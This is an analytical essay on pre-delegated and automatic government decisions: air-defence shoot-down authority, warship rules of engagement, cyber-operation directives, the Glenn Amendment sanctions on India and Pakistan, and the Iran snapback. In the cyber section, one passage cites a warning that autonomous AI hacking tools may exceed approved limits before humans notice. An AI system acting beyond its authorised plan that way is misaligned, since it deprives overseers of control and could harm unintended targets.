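Most intruders are small private aircraft that have strayed off course. Officers try the radio first, then send pilots to their aircraft, and launch only if the intruder still does not respond. The fighters or helicopters may escort the intruder to an airfield. The Washington wing alone had launched more than 4,000 times by 2013, and nobody had shot down an innocent aircraft. This is good evidence that the system handles routine false alarms safely, but since none of the intruders had been a hijacked airliner,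 it is much weaker evidence of how the system would handle one.

Canada shares NORAD with the United States but has kept the decision with its politicians, according to parliamentary testimony on openparliament.ca.

### The German ruling

Germany put the authority into its Aviation Security Act, which from January 2005 allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft that someone intended to use as a weapon against people, if nothing else could avert the immediate danger. The defence minister would give the order. As DW's *Court Scraps Law on Shooting Down Hijacked Planes* recounts, President Horst Köhler signed the act but urged the constitutional court to examine it. Six people brought a complaint against the act.

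The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* struck the provision down on two grounds, one of which was the division of powers. The constitution lets the federal government send troops to help with a natural disaster or a grave accident, but the judges held that those troops could not use military weapons. Parliament therefore had no power to pass the provision, which made it void even for an aircraft carrying only terrorists.

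The other ground was the right to life together with human dignity, and it applied only if innocent people were on board. The state would be using the passengers and crew as a means of saving others if it shot the plane down. The judges held that the constitution protects a life however little of it remains, rejecting the argument by the act's supporters that these people would die within minutes anyway. They also doubted that a minister could find out so quickly what was happening in the cabin. Passengers might be about to overpower the hijackers, as those on United 93 had tried to do.

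Better radar and more drills would reduce the doubts about information, but someone who accepts the argument from dignity would reject the shoot-down even if the minister knew every fact. The American rules rest on the opposite view, that killing the passengers is permissible when it is the only way to prevent a larger number of deaths.

In 2012 the German court relaxed the first ground and allowed military weapons in a catastrophe. In 2013 it ruled that the whole cabinet must decide on such a deployment, even in an emergency, and rejected a clause that let the defence minister act alone. A cabinet would have trouble deciding in the 6 to 16 minutes that the Americans might have had.

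### The Stark and the Vincennes

Two American warships in the Persian Gulf made opposite mistakes within 14 months of each other. Iran and Iraq were at war, and both were attacking shipping.

| | USS Stark, 17 May 1987 | USS Vincennes, 3 July 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | An Iraqi warplane, which fired two missiles | Iran Air 655, an airliner on a scheduled flight |
| What the crew assumed | It would fly past | It was an Iranian F-14 fighter |
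| Time available | About four minutes from the aircraft's turn towards the ship to the first hit | Just under four minutes from the captain's first warning to his decision |
| Response | None | Two missiles |
| Deaths | 37 sailors | 290 passengers and crew |
| Consequence for the captain | Severe reprimand and retirement | Cleared |

The rules of engagement, the standing instructions on when forces may fire, allowed both captains to shoot first at an aircraft that showed "hostile intent". Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, who investigated the attack on the Stark, concluded that the ship could have defended itself without having to "absorb the first hit", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*.

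An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (1987) defended Captain Glenn Brindel of the USS Stark. It argued that the rules were meant to avoid diplomatic incidents, and that he was right to keep the ship's computerised gun on a setting that needed a person to fire it. Brindel himself had hardly any time to respond, as the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* describes him entering the operations room as the second missile came in. A lookout had seen and reported the first missile, but nobody passed the report to the officer in charge of the weapons.

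After the attack, the navy revised the rules to stress that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to fire first. The Gulf also became more dangerous for American ships. They began escorting Kuwaiti tankers in July 1987 and fought a day-long battle with Iranian forces the following April. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off at 10:17.

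Before Captain Will Rogers fired at 10:24, he told his superior that an F-14 was approaching and that he meant to shoot unless it turned away. The superior agreed but told him to warn it first. The crew broadcast 12 warnings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. Many went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive.

The ship's data tapes show the aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code, according to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. But people in the operations room reported a military code, and some thought the aircraft was descending. Officers on another American ship, the Sides, judged the aircraft harmless seconds before Rogers fired.

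Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet* that Rogers "never received the clear evidence" that the aircraft had not come to join the battle. Rogers fired because he had no sign that it was harmless, whereas the Stark's officers had waited for a sign that the aircraft approaching their ship was hostile.

Suppose an unanswered attack would kill 37 people, as on the Stark, and a mistaken shot would kill 290. Counting lives alone, the captain should fire only if the chance of an attack is above 89% (290/327). If the attack might kill a cruiser's crew of about 400, the threshold drops to 42%. After the investigation, Secretary of Defence Frank Carlucci gave a simpler standard, that a captain's main responsibility under the rules is to protect the ship.

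A government that delegates a decision also influences it through whom it punishes afterwards. The treatment of the two captains favoured shooting early, since an officer who had seen Brindel's career end would have had reason to do so. Two incidents cannot prove that this influenced Rogers, and the gun battle and the faulty reports may be enough to explain his decision.

### NSPM-13 and cyber operations

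Under a directive President Obama signed in 2012, several agencies normally reviewed any proposed American attack on a foreign computer network, and the president had to approve operations with significant consequences. In 2016 a plan to disrupt the Islamic State's online propaganda led to weeks of argument over whether to warn the countries whose servers it would affect.

President Trump replaced that directive in August 2018 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, or NSPM-13. Its text is secret, but according to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Reconsidering "Unprecedented" Authorities for Military Cyber Operations*, it let the Defense Department and Cyber Command, the military's cyber headquarters, begin operations without prior White House approval. The Pentagon's chief lawyer said in 2020 that the memorandum delegated well-defined authorities for time-sensitive operations,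 but the definitions are not public.

The Washington Post reported that Cyber Command used its new powers during the November 2018 congressional elections to cut off the internet access of a Russian company that spread propaganda. In 2022 Representative Mike Gallagher credited the memorandum with "speed and agility", according to WisPolitics' *U.S. Rep. Gallagher Urges President to Preserve National Security Policy Memorandum 13*, but he gave no figures. Removing a review could plausibly have saved weeks in some cases, but nobody outside the government can check because it has not published how long approvals took before or after the change.

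Gallagher was objecting to the Biden administration's review of NSPM-13, which might have given other agencies more oversight. Press reports late that year indicated that the Pentagon would keep most of its authority, while the White House and the State Department would receive more information about planned operations. The delegation still appears to be in force. In August 2026 the legal commentary *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* compared a new programme with NSPM-13.

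That programme enlists private companies against foreign cybercriminals. Chertoff (2026), in *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations*, dates the memorandum behind it to 12 August. The companies carry out the operations but have no authority of their own. Two directors, chosen by the attorney general and the secretary of homeland security, must approve every operation in writing (Mayer Brown, 2026). Snell & Wilmer's *White House Memorandum Establishes Framework for Private Sector Participation* adds that the companies face yearly reviews and may have to post a bond of at least $1 million.

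Crowell & Moring's *License to Hack* warns that autonomous AI tools will outpace human oversight and may exceed approved limits. Requiring two signatures on a plan offers little protection if the software departs from the plan before anyone notices.

### Conditions that made delegation safer

Arnold and Wherley both acted before receiving formal permission on 11 September, but Arnold's decision was much safer because it only put fighters in the air. Governments can delegate a reversible step like that fairly freely while keeping tighter control over firing missiles. Cyber operations fall somewhere between the two. An operator can often restore a blocked connection, but malicious code may spread to computers that nobody meant to attack.

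How specific the condition for firing is also matters. Under a "hostile intent" standard, the Vincennes' officers had to infer what a pilot was thinking. If the rule had also required a descending flight path, a second officer could have checked the display for one. But an attacker who learns a narrow condition can stay just outside it, and planners may not foresee the kind of attack that comes. The hijacking procedures in place in 2001 did not anticipate hijackers who meant to crash the planes.

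Reporting upward helps only if the superior knows something the subordinate does not. Rogers reported the aircraft before firing, and his superior agreed, relying on the same mistaken identification. Officers on the Sides had judged the aircraft more accurately but had no part in the decision. Requiring confirmation from a second ship might have prevented the shot, though it would have used up some of the four minutes.

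Later review depends on records, because the people involved often remember events wrongly. According to the first public account, Iran Air 655 was diving, was outside its air corridor and was flying at more than 500 miles an hour. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation corrected all three points within weeks. Arnold gave the 9/11 Commission an inaccurate account in 2003, and its staff established the real sequence from recordings that he said he had not known about. Cyber Command presumably keeps logs as well, but only people with access to secret files can compare them with officials' public statements.

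## Sanctions that the law imposes automatically

The US Congress has sometimes tried to remove the choice that delegation leaves to the president by passing laws under which certain actions by a foreign government trigger a fixed list of penalties. Legislators suspected that a president who needed a government's help would otherwise find reasons not to punish it.

### The Glenn Amendment

The best-known of these laws is named after Senator John Glenn. Congress first passed it in 1977, restated it in 1981 and gave it its modern form in 1994, as section 102(b) of the Arms Export Control Act. According to *Nuclear Sanctions* (Grimmett, 2001), a legal guide written for Congress, the penalties follow when the president determines that a "non-nuclear-weapon state" has received or detonated a nuclear explosive device.

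Both terms have precise definitions. A non-nuclear-weapon state is any country that had not built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so India remained one after its first test in 1974. An explosive device counts as nuclear if its makers designed it to release more nuclear energy in an instant than a pound of TNT would. Once the president has made the determination, the government must "forthwith":

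- end foreign aid, except humanitarian aid and food
- end arms sales and cancel export licences for weapons
- end military financing
- refuse government credit and loan guarantees
- oppose loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the World Bank and similar lenders, except for basic human needs
- forbid American banks to lend to the foreign government, except for food purchases
- forbid exports of specified goods and technology

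The president could delay the penalties once, for up to 30 days of a congressional session, by certifying that immediate sanctions would harm national security. That certification also let Congress use a faster procedure to authorise a waiver. Without that authorisation, the president could not waive the penalties, and the law provided no way to end them once they began. Many sanctions end when the offending behaviour stops, but these were imposed for an explosion, which a country cannot undo.

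Congress left out the waiver more because it distrusted President Reagan than because of a theory of deterrence. *The Economic Impacts of the 1998 Sanctions on India and Pakistan* (Morrow and Carriere, 1999) quotes Leonard Weiss, Glenn's senior aide, on the reason. In 1981 Reagan wanted Pakistan's help in arming the Afghan resistance against the Soviet army. Legislators feared that he would overlook a Pakistani nuclear test, so they gave him no power to waive the sanctions.

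### From the tests to the waivers

For 21 years nobody triggered the law. Then two countries did so in the same month.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May 1998 | India announces three nuclear tests |
| 13 May | India announces two more; President Clinton makes the determination and orders sanctions |
| 28 May | Pakistan announces five tests |
| 30 May | Pakistan announces a sixth; Clinton orders the same sanctions |
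| 18 June | The administration publishes its plan for carrying them out |
| 14 July | A new law exempts credit for farm exports |
| 21 October | Congress lets the president waive most of the economic penalties for a year |
| Early November | Clinton announces that he will ease the sanctions; the formal waiver follows on 1 December |
| October 1999 | Congress removes the time limit on waivers and extends them to the military penalties |
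| 22 September 2001 | President George W. Bush waives the remaining nuclear sanctions on both countries |

Asking whether the Glenn Amendment worked can mean asking whether it made the response faster, discouraged the tests, or imposed lasting penalties. The answers differ, and all depend partly on how much the sanctions hurt.

### What the sanctions cost

The direct losses to India were small. Morrow and Carriere put the cancelled American aid at $51.3 million. The Export-Import Bank, which finances American exports, stopped work on deals that would have supported about $500 million of sales. Japan, which imposed its own sanctions, cancelled $1.2 billion in development loans, but India continued to receive most of the foreign loans already agreed.

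Private investors mattered more. From April to June 1998, India's net inflow of capital was about $4.2 billion lower than a year earlier, or about 1% of national income. The Bombay stock market fell about 27% between the tests and the end of the year, while other Asian markets fell 4%. Morrow and Carriere blame most of the fall in Bombay on India's economic policies, because the market did not recover when the sanctions ended. But prices also moved with news from Washington, falling nearly 10% relative to the rest of Asia after the announcement of 18 June and rising about 12% after the Senate voted to exempt farm credit. India could absorb the shock because it had $26 billion in foreign reserves and raised another $4 billion by selling bonds to Indians abroad.

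Pakistan was in a much weaker position. An earlier law had already ended most American aid, so the White House fact sheet *Glenn Amendment* identified the rule on international lending as the most significant new restriction. Pakistan was waiting for $1.2 billion from the IMF. The United States held less than 18% of the votes there, but other large shareholders helped it delay the money. Pakistan's reserves fell from $1.4 billion in April to $458 million in early November, and its currency lost 28% on the open market by mid-July. The government had predicted 6% growth for the financial year that began in July but later reported 3.1%. The government had made matters worse by freezing foreign-currency accounts on the day of the tests, which stopped Pakistanis abroad from sending money home.

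The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Overview and Analysis of the Economic Impact of U.S. Sanctions* (1999) describes smaller effects. It found a "relatively minimal" impact on India, whose government estimated the cost in 1998 at $1.5 billion, or about a third of 1% of national income. The commission also used a trade model to estimate annual losses if the sanctions returned: $320 million for India, $161 million for the United States and $57 million for Pakistan.

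The commission was less consistent about Pakistan. Its abstract describes a "more pronounced" effect there, while its executive summary says the effect may have been small and notes that the economy grew by 5.4% in 1998. That figure probably covers the financial year that ended in June, a month after the tests, since Morrow and Carriere give almost the same rate for that year. A trade model would also have trouble capturing a collapse of confidence. Morrow and Carriere are therefore more convincing on Pakistan, though they measured the combined effect of a coalition's actions and Pakistan's own mistakes, and the American law alone would have had a much smaller effect.

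### A fast order and a slow response

Because the law imposed sanctions automatically, nobody in Washington had to spend time deciding whether to respond to the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998. Clinton ordered sanctions two days after each country's first test. The Export-Import Bank closed to new Indian business on the day he sanctioned India, and the State Department published its cancellation of arms export licences a week later.

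Officials still had to work out what the sanctions required. In two decades no agency had written rules for carrying out the Glenn Amendment, and Congress had left terms such as "humanitarian aid" undefined. The eight agencies that helped administer the penalties took 36 days after the first order to produce the plan of 18 June, and the Commerce Department did not issue its full export rules until 19 November. By then Clinton had announced that he would ease the sanctions.

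The ban on bank loans hardly took effect. Regulators struggled to apply it to India because the Indian government was so deeply involved in banking. Officials argued about the wording all summer, and Morrow and Carriere report that the Treasury eventually found an interpretation that exempted American banks.

With the Glenn Amendment, Congress had created an automatic trigger but no prepared option, whereas officials had a prepared option for the 2022 sanctions on Russia but no automatic trigger. A government can also act quickly by ordinary decision if it is angry enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response*, Japan announced that it was suspending aid loans to India on 14 May, one day after Clinton's order. The Glenn Amendment probably saved Washington some days of argument, though the number is unknown.

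### India knew the price

Senator Richard Lugar observed soon after the tests that the threat of sanctions had deterred neither country. India knew of the threat. In December 1995, American satellites detected preparations at its test site. Strobe Talbott, then the deputy secretary of state, recounts in *Engaging India* (2004) that Ambassador Frank Wisner went to see the prime minister's principal secretary and warned him that a test would bring the full Glenn sanctions.

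India did not test that winter. Its former president Ramaswamy Venkataraman later said that governments had shelved tests in 1983 and 1995 because of international pressure. The same law was in force in 1998, when a new government led by the Bharatiya Janata Party was in power. The party had long wanted to test, and its fragile coalition stood to gain from a popular show of strength. It is less clear how its leaders weighed the expected penalties, but the penalties can hardly have surprised them.

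Pakistan had even less doubt about the consequences of a test, because it had just watched Clinton impose the sanctions on India. It also had more to lose. Talbott flew to Islamabad to argue against a test. It was unclear what he would offer, but the Congressional Research Service reports that observers often mentioned a settlement over undelivered F-16 fighters as a possible incentive. Clinton could add rewards for restraint, but he could not promise to soften the sanctions. Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif tested anyway and called the decision "inevitable".

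Supporters of the law can reply that it may have delayed the tests. Pakistan probably acquired the ability to make a nuclear weapon in the 1980s but did not test one for about a decade. The events of 1983 and 1995 also support that argument, although "international pressure" includes much more than one law. Another reason for the delay, the Congressional Research Service suggests, is that leaders in each country wanted the other to test first.

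The law may also deter other governments from testing. Morrow and Carriere thought that countries considering a test in future might depend more on foreign investors than India did, and would notice what had happened to India's markets. They therefore wanted Congress to keep the sanctions automatic, because they expected a threat that a president could easily withdraw to be a weaker deterrent. But they conceded that the law made no difference to the countries then most interested in nuclear weapons, such as North Korea, because existing sanctions and their own policies had already isolated them. North Korea tested in 2006. Any cases in which the law deterred a test are hard to find, because governments seldom announce that they have decided against one.

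### The wheat auction

Congress began to dismantle the sanctions on India two months after they were imposed. Hathaway traces the change to American farmers in *Confrontation and Retreat*, an article for the Arms Control Association. Pakistan was the largest foreign buyer of American white wheat and planned an auction in mid-July. Farmers could not compete without government credit guarantees, which the drafters of the Glenn Amendment had forgotten to exempt, though they had exempted food in several other clauses.

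The Senate voted 98 to 0 for an exemption on 9 July. It became law on 14 July, and the auction for 365,000 tonnes closed the next day. Members of the House hardly mentioned nuclear proliferation in their debate. Senator Mitch McConnell complained that the ban "does not make a difference on the dinner table in Islamabad" but would in Topeka, Kansas.

Glenn had kept a broader waiver out of the Senate's farm bill by threatening to block it. Days later the Senate passed that waiver separately, while he was away training for a flight on the space shuttle. The waiver became law in October for one year and also covered the older nuclear sanctions on Pakistan. In 1999 Congress removed the time limit and extended the waiver to the military penalties. Hathaway points out that, 17 months after its tests, Pakistan was in a better position under American non-proliferation law than at any time since 1990.

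The State Department wanted India and Pakistan to sign the treaty banning nuclear tests and stop producing material for bombs. Its bargaining position was also weaker because it at first had no authority to offer relief from the sanctions. Clinton justified the November waiver by pointing to commitments from both countries about further testing, but neither signed the treaty.

Congress did keep one automatic element in the 1999 law by providing that the waivers would lapse for either country if it tested again. This gave both governments a reason to hold back, which the original sanctions had largely failed to do after the first tests because they had no end date.

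### How presidents handled Pakistan

Even before Congress acted, officials found some leeway in how to interpret the penalties. The law required the United States to oppose most international loans. In July 1998 the administration said it would not oppose talks on IMF lending to Pakistan and would abstain when the board voted on an agreement. Grimmett notes that the administration considered an abstention enough to satisfy the law.

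The Symington Amendment of 1976 barred most aid to countries that traded in uranium enrichment equipment outside international safeguards. President Carter cut off aid to Pakistan under it in 1979 because of a secret enrichment plant. At the end of that year the Soviet army entered Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for supplying the Afghan resistance. Presidents then used waivers and determinations to continue American aid to Pakistan from 1982 to 1990.

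In 1985 Congress added the Pressler Amendment, which applied only to Pakistan and meant that a president could no longer keep aid going by staying silent. Aid would stop each year unless he signed a statement certifying that Pakistan did not "possess" a nuclear device and that American help would make it much less likely to acquire one.

Reagan and George H. W. Bush signed the certification every year through October 1989. Their administrations read the word "possess" narrowly, so that having the parts of a bomb did not necessarily count as possessing one. In October 1990, Bush declined to certify, and aid stopped. Pakistan's programme had advanced by then, which may be enough to explain the change. But the last Soviet troops had left Afghanistan in February 1989, so Washington also had much less to lose by answering truthfully.

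Congress seems to have learned from the argument about parts. When it rewrote the Glenn Amendment in 1994, it adopted a definition that covered a nuclear device "whether assembled or disassembled". A more precise definition helps, but the 1998 tests were easy to classify mainly because both governments boasted about them.

### Was it a coup?

A coup is harder to define than a nuclear explosion. Since the 1980s, American spending laws have barred most aid to a government after the military deposes its duly elected leader. Aid can resume once the president determines that a democratically elected government has taken office. The Clinton administration applied this ban after General Pervez Musharraf seized power in Pakistan in October 1999, but it had little effect because earlier sanctions had left few programmes to cut.

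Egypt received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid and kept a peace treaty with Israel that Washington valued highly. On 3 July 2013, the Egyptian army removed President Mohamed Morsi, whom voters had elected a year earlier. The Obama administration could not waive the coup clause, which bans aid after a military coup. Later that month the State Department announced that the law did not require it to decide whether a coup had occurred, and that deciding would not serve the national interest. Because the department never made that decision, the ban did not take effect.

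The administration did withhold some aircraft, tanks and money that October, and released the weapons in 2015. It could choose the items and the timing because it had avoided the automatic rule. Denying officials a waiver may therefore shift the pressure to the earlier decision about whether to name the event, since they can avoid the rule by declining to name it. They may also delay naming it. Soldiers overthrew Niger's elected president on 26 July 2023, and the State Department did not formally call it a coup until 10 October.

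### Deadlines in the chemical weapons law

A legislature can try to prevent such delays by setting a deadline for the determination, as the 1991 American law on chemical and biological weapons does. Once persuasive information reaches the executive branch, the president has 60 days to determine whether a foreign government has used such weapons. If the president determines that it has, a first set of sanctions follows. A second, heavier set follows three months later unless the president certifies that the government has stopped, has given reliable assurances and is allowing inspections. The president can waive either set.

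On 4 March 2018, Russian agents poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The British prime minister, Theresa May, publicly blamed Russia on 12 March. Counted from that day, the 60 days ended on 11 May. The United States made its determination on 6 August, 155 days after the attack. The second set of sanctions was due in November, but the United States did not impose it until August 2019.

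The United States had responded much sooner by ordinary decision, when President Trump expelled 60 Russian officials on 26 March 2018, three weeks after the poisoning. The sanctions law was slower partly because missing its deadlines had no automatic consequence, so the sanctions did not begin until the president made a finding.

### The snapback on Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from United Nations sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore those sanctions if Iran broke the limits, but Russia or China could veto any new Security Council resolution. The negotiators therefore arranged for the sanctions to return unless the Council voted to keep them off.

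Security Council Report, an organisation that follows the Council's work, explains the steps in its briefing *Iran* (2025). The Council adopted them in Resolution 2231. A party that believed Iran was guilty of "significant non-performance" could take the dispute to a joint commission, which had up to 35 days to resolve it. If that failed, the party could notify the Security Council, which then had to vote within 30 days on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions came back.

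The snapback reversed the usual effect of the veto, which lets one permanent member block sanctions that all the others want. Any permanent member could instead restore sanctions that all the others opposed, by vetoing the resolution to continue the relief. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this, because the only resolution they could veto was the one continuing the relief, which they supported.

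The snapback still depended on a government deciding to trigger it, and on whether that government had the right to do so. The United States left the agreement in 2018 and tried to trigger the snapback in August 2020. Most other Council members dismissed the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant.

Britain, France and Germany were still participants, but they hesitated for years. They began the dispute procedure in January 2020, then suspended it while they looked for a diplomatic solution. Meanwhile Iran enriched uranium to 60% purity, above the agreed limit of 3.67% and fairly close to the 90% or so needed for weapons. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran stopped cooperating with the UN's nuclear inspectors.

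By then the Europeans were running out of time. Resolution 2231 would expire on 18 October 2025, and Russia would take over the Council's presidency at the start of that month. On 28 August they notified the Council that Iran had more than 8,400 kilograms of enriched uranium, over 40 times the limit. They probably acted more because of the expiry date than because of any single violation.

The 30 days left some room for bargaining. The Europeans offered to extend the resolution temporarily if Iran let inspectors return, accounted for its highly enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 10 September the head of the inspection agency announced an agreement with Iran on resuming cooperation, but it had no deadlines, and the Europeans did not think it met their terms.

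South Korea, which held the Security Council presidency in September, put the resolution to continue the sanctions relief to a vote on 19 September. Four members voted for it, nine voted against and two abstained. It needed nine votes in favour, so it would have failed even without a veto. Security Council Report recorded that a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the snapback by six months lost by the same margin on 26 September. Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025) gave the deadline as 8 p.m. on 27 September. That was midnight GMT, which explains why some governments date the return of sanctions to the 28th.

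### A dispute about whether it happened

After the vote on 26 September, Russia's delegate denied that any snapback had taken place or ever would, according to RFE/RL (2025). Russia, China and Iran argued that the Europeans had lost their right to use the mechanism by keeping some of their own sanctions and failing to deliver the promised economic benefits. They also claimed that the Europeans had not completed the dispute procedure. After 18 October they added that the resolution had expired. In Global Issues' *Security Council remains divided over Iran nuclear programme, sanctions stay in place* (2025), Iran's ambassador maintains that the resolution no longer has legal effect.

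Britain, France and the United States reply that the snapback was complete before the expiry date. A British delegate told the United Nations that six earlier resolutions were back in force and that every member state had to obey them. UN staff agree, according to *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, a UN press release from June 2026. The position of the three European governments looks stronger, since they never left the agreement and the Council held the vote that the procedure required. But the Council has no neutral judge to settle the question, and two permanent members still act as if the sanctions do not exist.

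Their opposition matters because restoring the sanctions did not restore the people who monitored them. The old resolutions provided for a committee to oversee the sanctions and a panel of experts to investigate violations. Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) reports that Council members could not agree on a chair for the committee. In April 2026, Russia and China rejected the candidates for the panel and apparently blocked an American request to update the list of sanctioned people and companies. The committee therefore could not oversee the sanctions effectively.

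The panel's mandate was also due to expire, on 26 September 2026. The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* notes that the committee has no fixed term. Keeping the panel required a new Council resolution, which was subject to the ordinary veto. The Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) reports that 11 members voted on 17 September to extend the panel for a year, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. Russia's delegation again argued that the underlying resolution had expired, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

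Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told RFE/RL in September 2025 that he would judge the snapback by whether Western governments could recreate the panel. They could not, and France said after the veto that it would study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one Western governments and their partners set up after Russia ended the UN's monitoring of sanctions on North Korea in 2024.

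## When a fixed trigger beats a fresh decision

A legislature that writes an automatic trigger prefers a decision it makes early, knowing little about the crisis, to one that officials could make on the day with the facts in front of them. That preference makes sense only if five premises are true:

1. Delay is costly.
2. Officials can define the triggering event and see whether it has happened.
3. The prepared response will fit the event.
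4. The government will keep the commitment when the time comes.
5. Others cannot exploit it.

A single false premise can spoil a commitment. Congress soon gave up the Glenn Amendment's penalties, even though their trigger was easy to observe. Furtherance allowed a fast response, but that response might not have fitted the attack.

Someone also has to decide how likely a danger must be before it is worth acting on, whether a minister makes the final choice or a rule determines it.

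### How likely the danger has to be

*Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples of this problem, which doctors face constantly. A doctor may treat a patient for malaria even when malaria is not very likely, because the disease can kill quickly. But a doctor will want to be nearly certain that a patient has cancer before starting chemotherapy, because the treatment does so much harm.

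Suppose that acting on a real danger saves L and acting on a false alarm costs C. If the probability of danger is p, acting gains L with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p. On average it pays to act when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which works out as:

p > C/(C + L)

If L is nine times C, the threshold is 10%. *How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) uses the same formula, with the benefit of treatment as L and its harm as C. The thresholds for the captain of the Vincennes also came from this formula.

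The harder part is working out p. Imagine that a government checks every month for a danger that is present 1% of the time. Its detector catches 90% of real cases and gives a false alarm in 5% of the safe months. Over 10,000 months, the results would on average look like this:

| | Danger | No danger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

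When the alarm sounds, the chance of danger is therefore 90 in 585, or about 15%. The detector is fairly good, but safe months are so common that even a small error rate makes most alarms false.

If L is 20 times C, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, and the alarm justifies a response. Responding every time would save 1,800C over the whole period and waste 495C. If L is only three times C, the threshold is 25%. Responding every time would then save 270C and still waste 495C, so the government would do better to ignore the detector.

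Reducing false alarms helps much more here than catching the last few real cases. A detector that never missed a danger would raise the 15% only to 17%. One that gave false alarms in 1% of safe months instead of 5% would raise it to 48%, enough to justify acting even when L is only three times C.

These results assume that the danger is present 1% of the time, which may be little better than a guess for something that has never happened. If the true figure were 0.1%, an alarm would mean less than a 2% chance of danger, which is too low to act on even when L is 20 times C. People may disagree about an automatic trigger because they estimate this figure differently.

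There is some reason to settle C and L before a crisis. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 people, nearly all of them practising doctors, descriptions of patients who might have a blood clot in the lung or a relapse of leukaemia. Fewer chose to treat as the benefit shrank relative to the harm, as the formula predicts. But a model that combined the calculation with regret and other quick reactions fitted their choices better than the calculation alone, even though the researchers had told them the correct threshold for the first version of each case. The study was small and concerned medicine, but a minister who expects to be blamed for one kind of mistake is probably influenced in a similar way. Legislators writing a rule in a quiet year have the opposite weakness, since they can easily underrate the harm of a false alarm when nobody has suffered it yet.

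### Small first steps

A response that one alarm doesn't justify can often be split into smaller steps. If L is three times C, a 15% chance of danger falls short of the 25% threshold for the full response. But suppose a smaller first step wastes only a tenth of C on a false alarm and saves C if the danger is real. Its threshold is 0.1/(0.1 + 1), or about 9%, so the alarm justifies taking it.

Officials then check a second, independent detector that is as accurate as the first. A real danger is 18 times as likely as a safe month to set it off. If it sounds, the chance of danger rises to about 77%, and officials can order the full response. If it stays silent, the chance drops to about 2%, and they can undo the first step.

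This is a good reason to make the first step automatic and leave the larger step to a person or a stricter trigger. General Arnold's early launch of fighters on 11 September was a first step of this kind.

However, the first step has to be as minor and reversible as it looks, which Russia's mobilisation in 1914 was not. The two detectors must also be able to fail separately, unlike two screens that take their data from the same faulty computer, as happened at NORAD in 1980.

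### What another week is worth

A government that waits today can usually still act next week, when it will know more, so anyone arguing for speed has to account for the benefit of waiting.

Regnier and Harr, in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*, study when ports and bases in a hurricane's path should prepare. In the usual model, a site's managers decide once whether to protect it. Regnier and Harr instead have them choose again every six hours, when a new forecast arrives, between protecting the site and waiting. Preparing costs more as the storm gets closer, but the forecast also gets better. Under the paper's rule, managers should prepare when the loss they expect to avoid exceeds the cost of preparing by more than the value of waiting.

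In the detector example, the better policy depends on how much a delay reduces the saving from responding to a real danger. With L at 20 times C, responding to an alarm at once gains about 2.2C on average. If the government instead waits a week for the second detector and responds only if it also sounds, it avoids 95% of the false alarms but misses a tenth of the real dangers. Waiting is better if the delay reduces the saving in a real danger from 20C to 18C, because it then gains about 2.5C. If the delay reduces the saving to 12C, waiting gains only 1.6C. The two policies break even when the delay reduces the saving by about 18%.

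Much the same calculation applies to choosing between a fixed trigger and a fresh decision, because officials who deliberate are in effect waiting for evidence while they make telephone calls, argue and look at the photographs again. The trigger does better when the time they would take matters more than what they would learn.

Acting early can mean accepting many false alarms. According to *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, officials who want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be unnecessary, and in some places more than 90%. Deciding 48 hours ahead instead of 72 could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

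Regnier (2020), in *What Is Six Hours Worth?*, finds that in some regions, each six hours cut from the time needed to prepare can reduce the false alarm rate by more than 10%. A government that already has the plan, the legal authority and the people in place can act faster, so it can wait for a better forecast. Prepared options and pre-delegation can therefore partly replace an automatic trigger, and they are probably the better choice in slow-moving crises. They help less when the danger grows quickly, or when the evidence will not improve much before it is too late to act.

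### Events officials can see and responses that fit

Governments often fear something other than what they can most easily measure. Lebovic (2016) argues that policymakers judged Iran's nuclear programme with measures that were bound to mislead them, because the central problem was Iran's intentions. American officials had made a similar mistake with Soviet weapons, paying more attention to capabilities and treaty loopholes than to Soviet motives.

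A trigger can still work if the response makes sense whatever the other side intends. More frequent inspections are useful whether a state is planning a bomb or keeping the option open. An air strike is much harder to justify without knowing which of these the state is doing.

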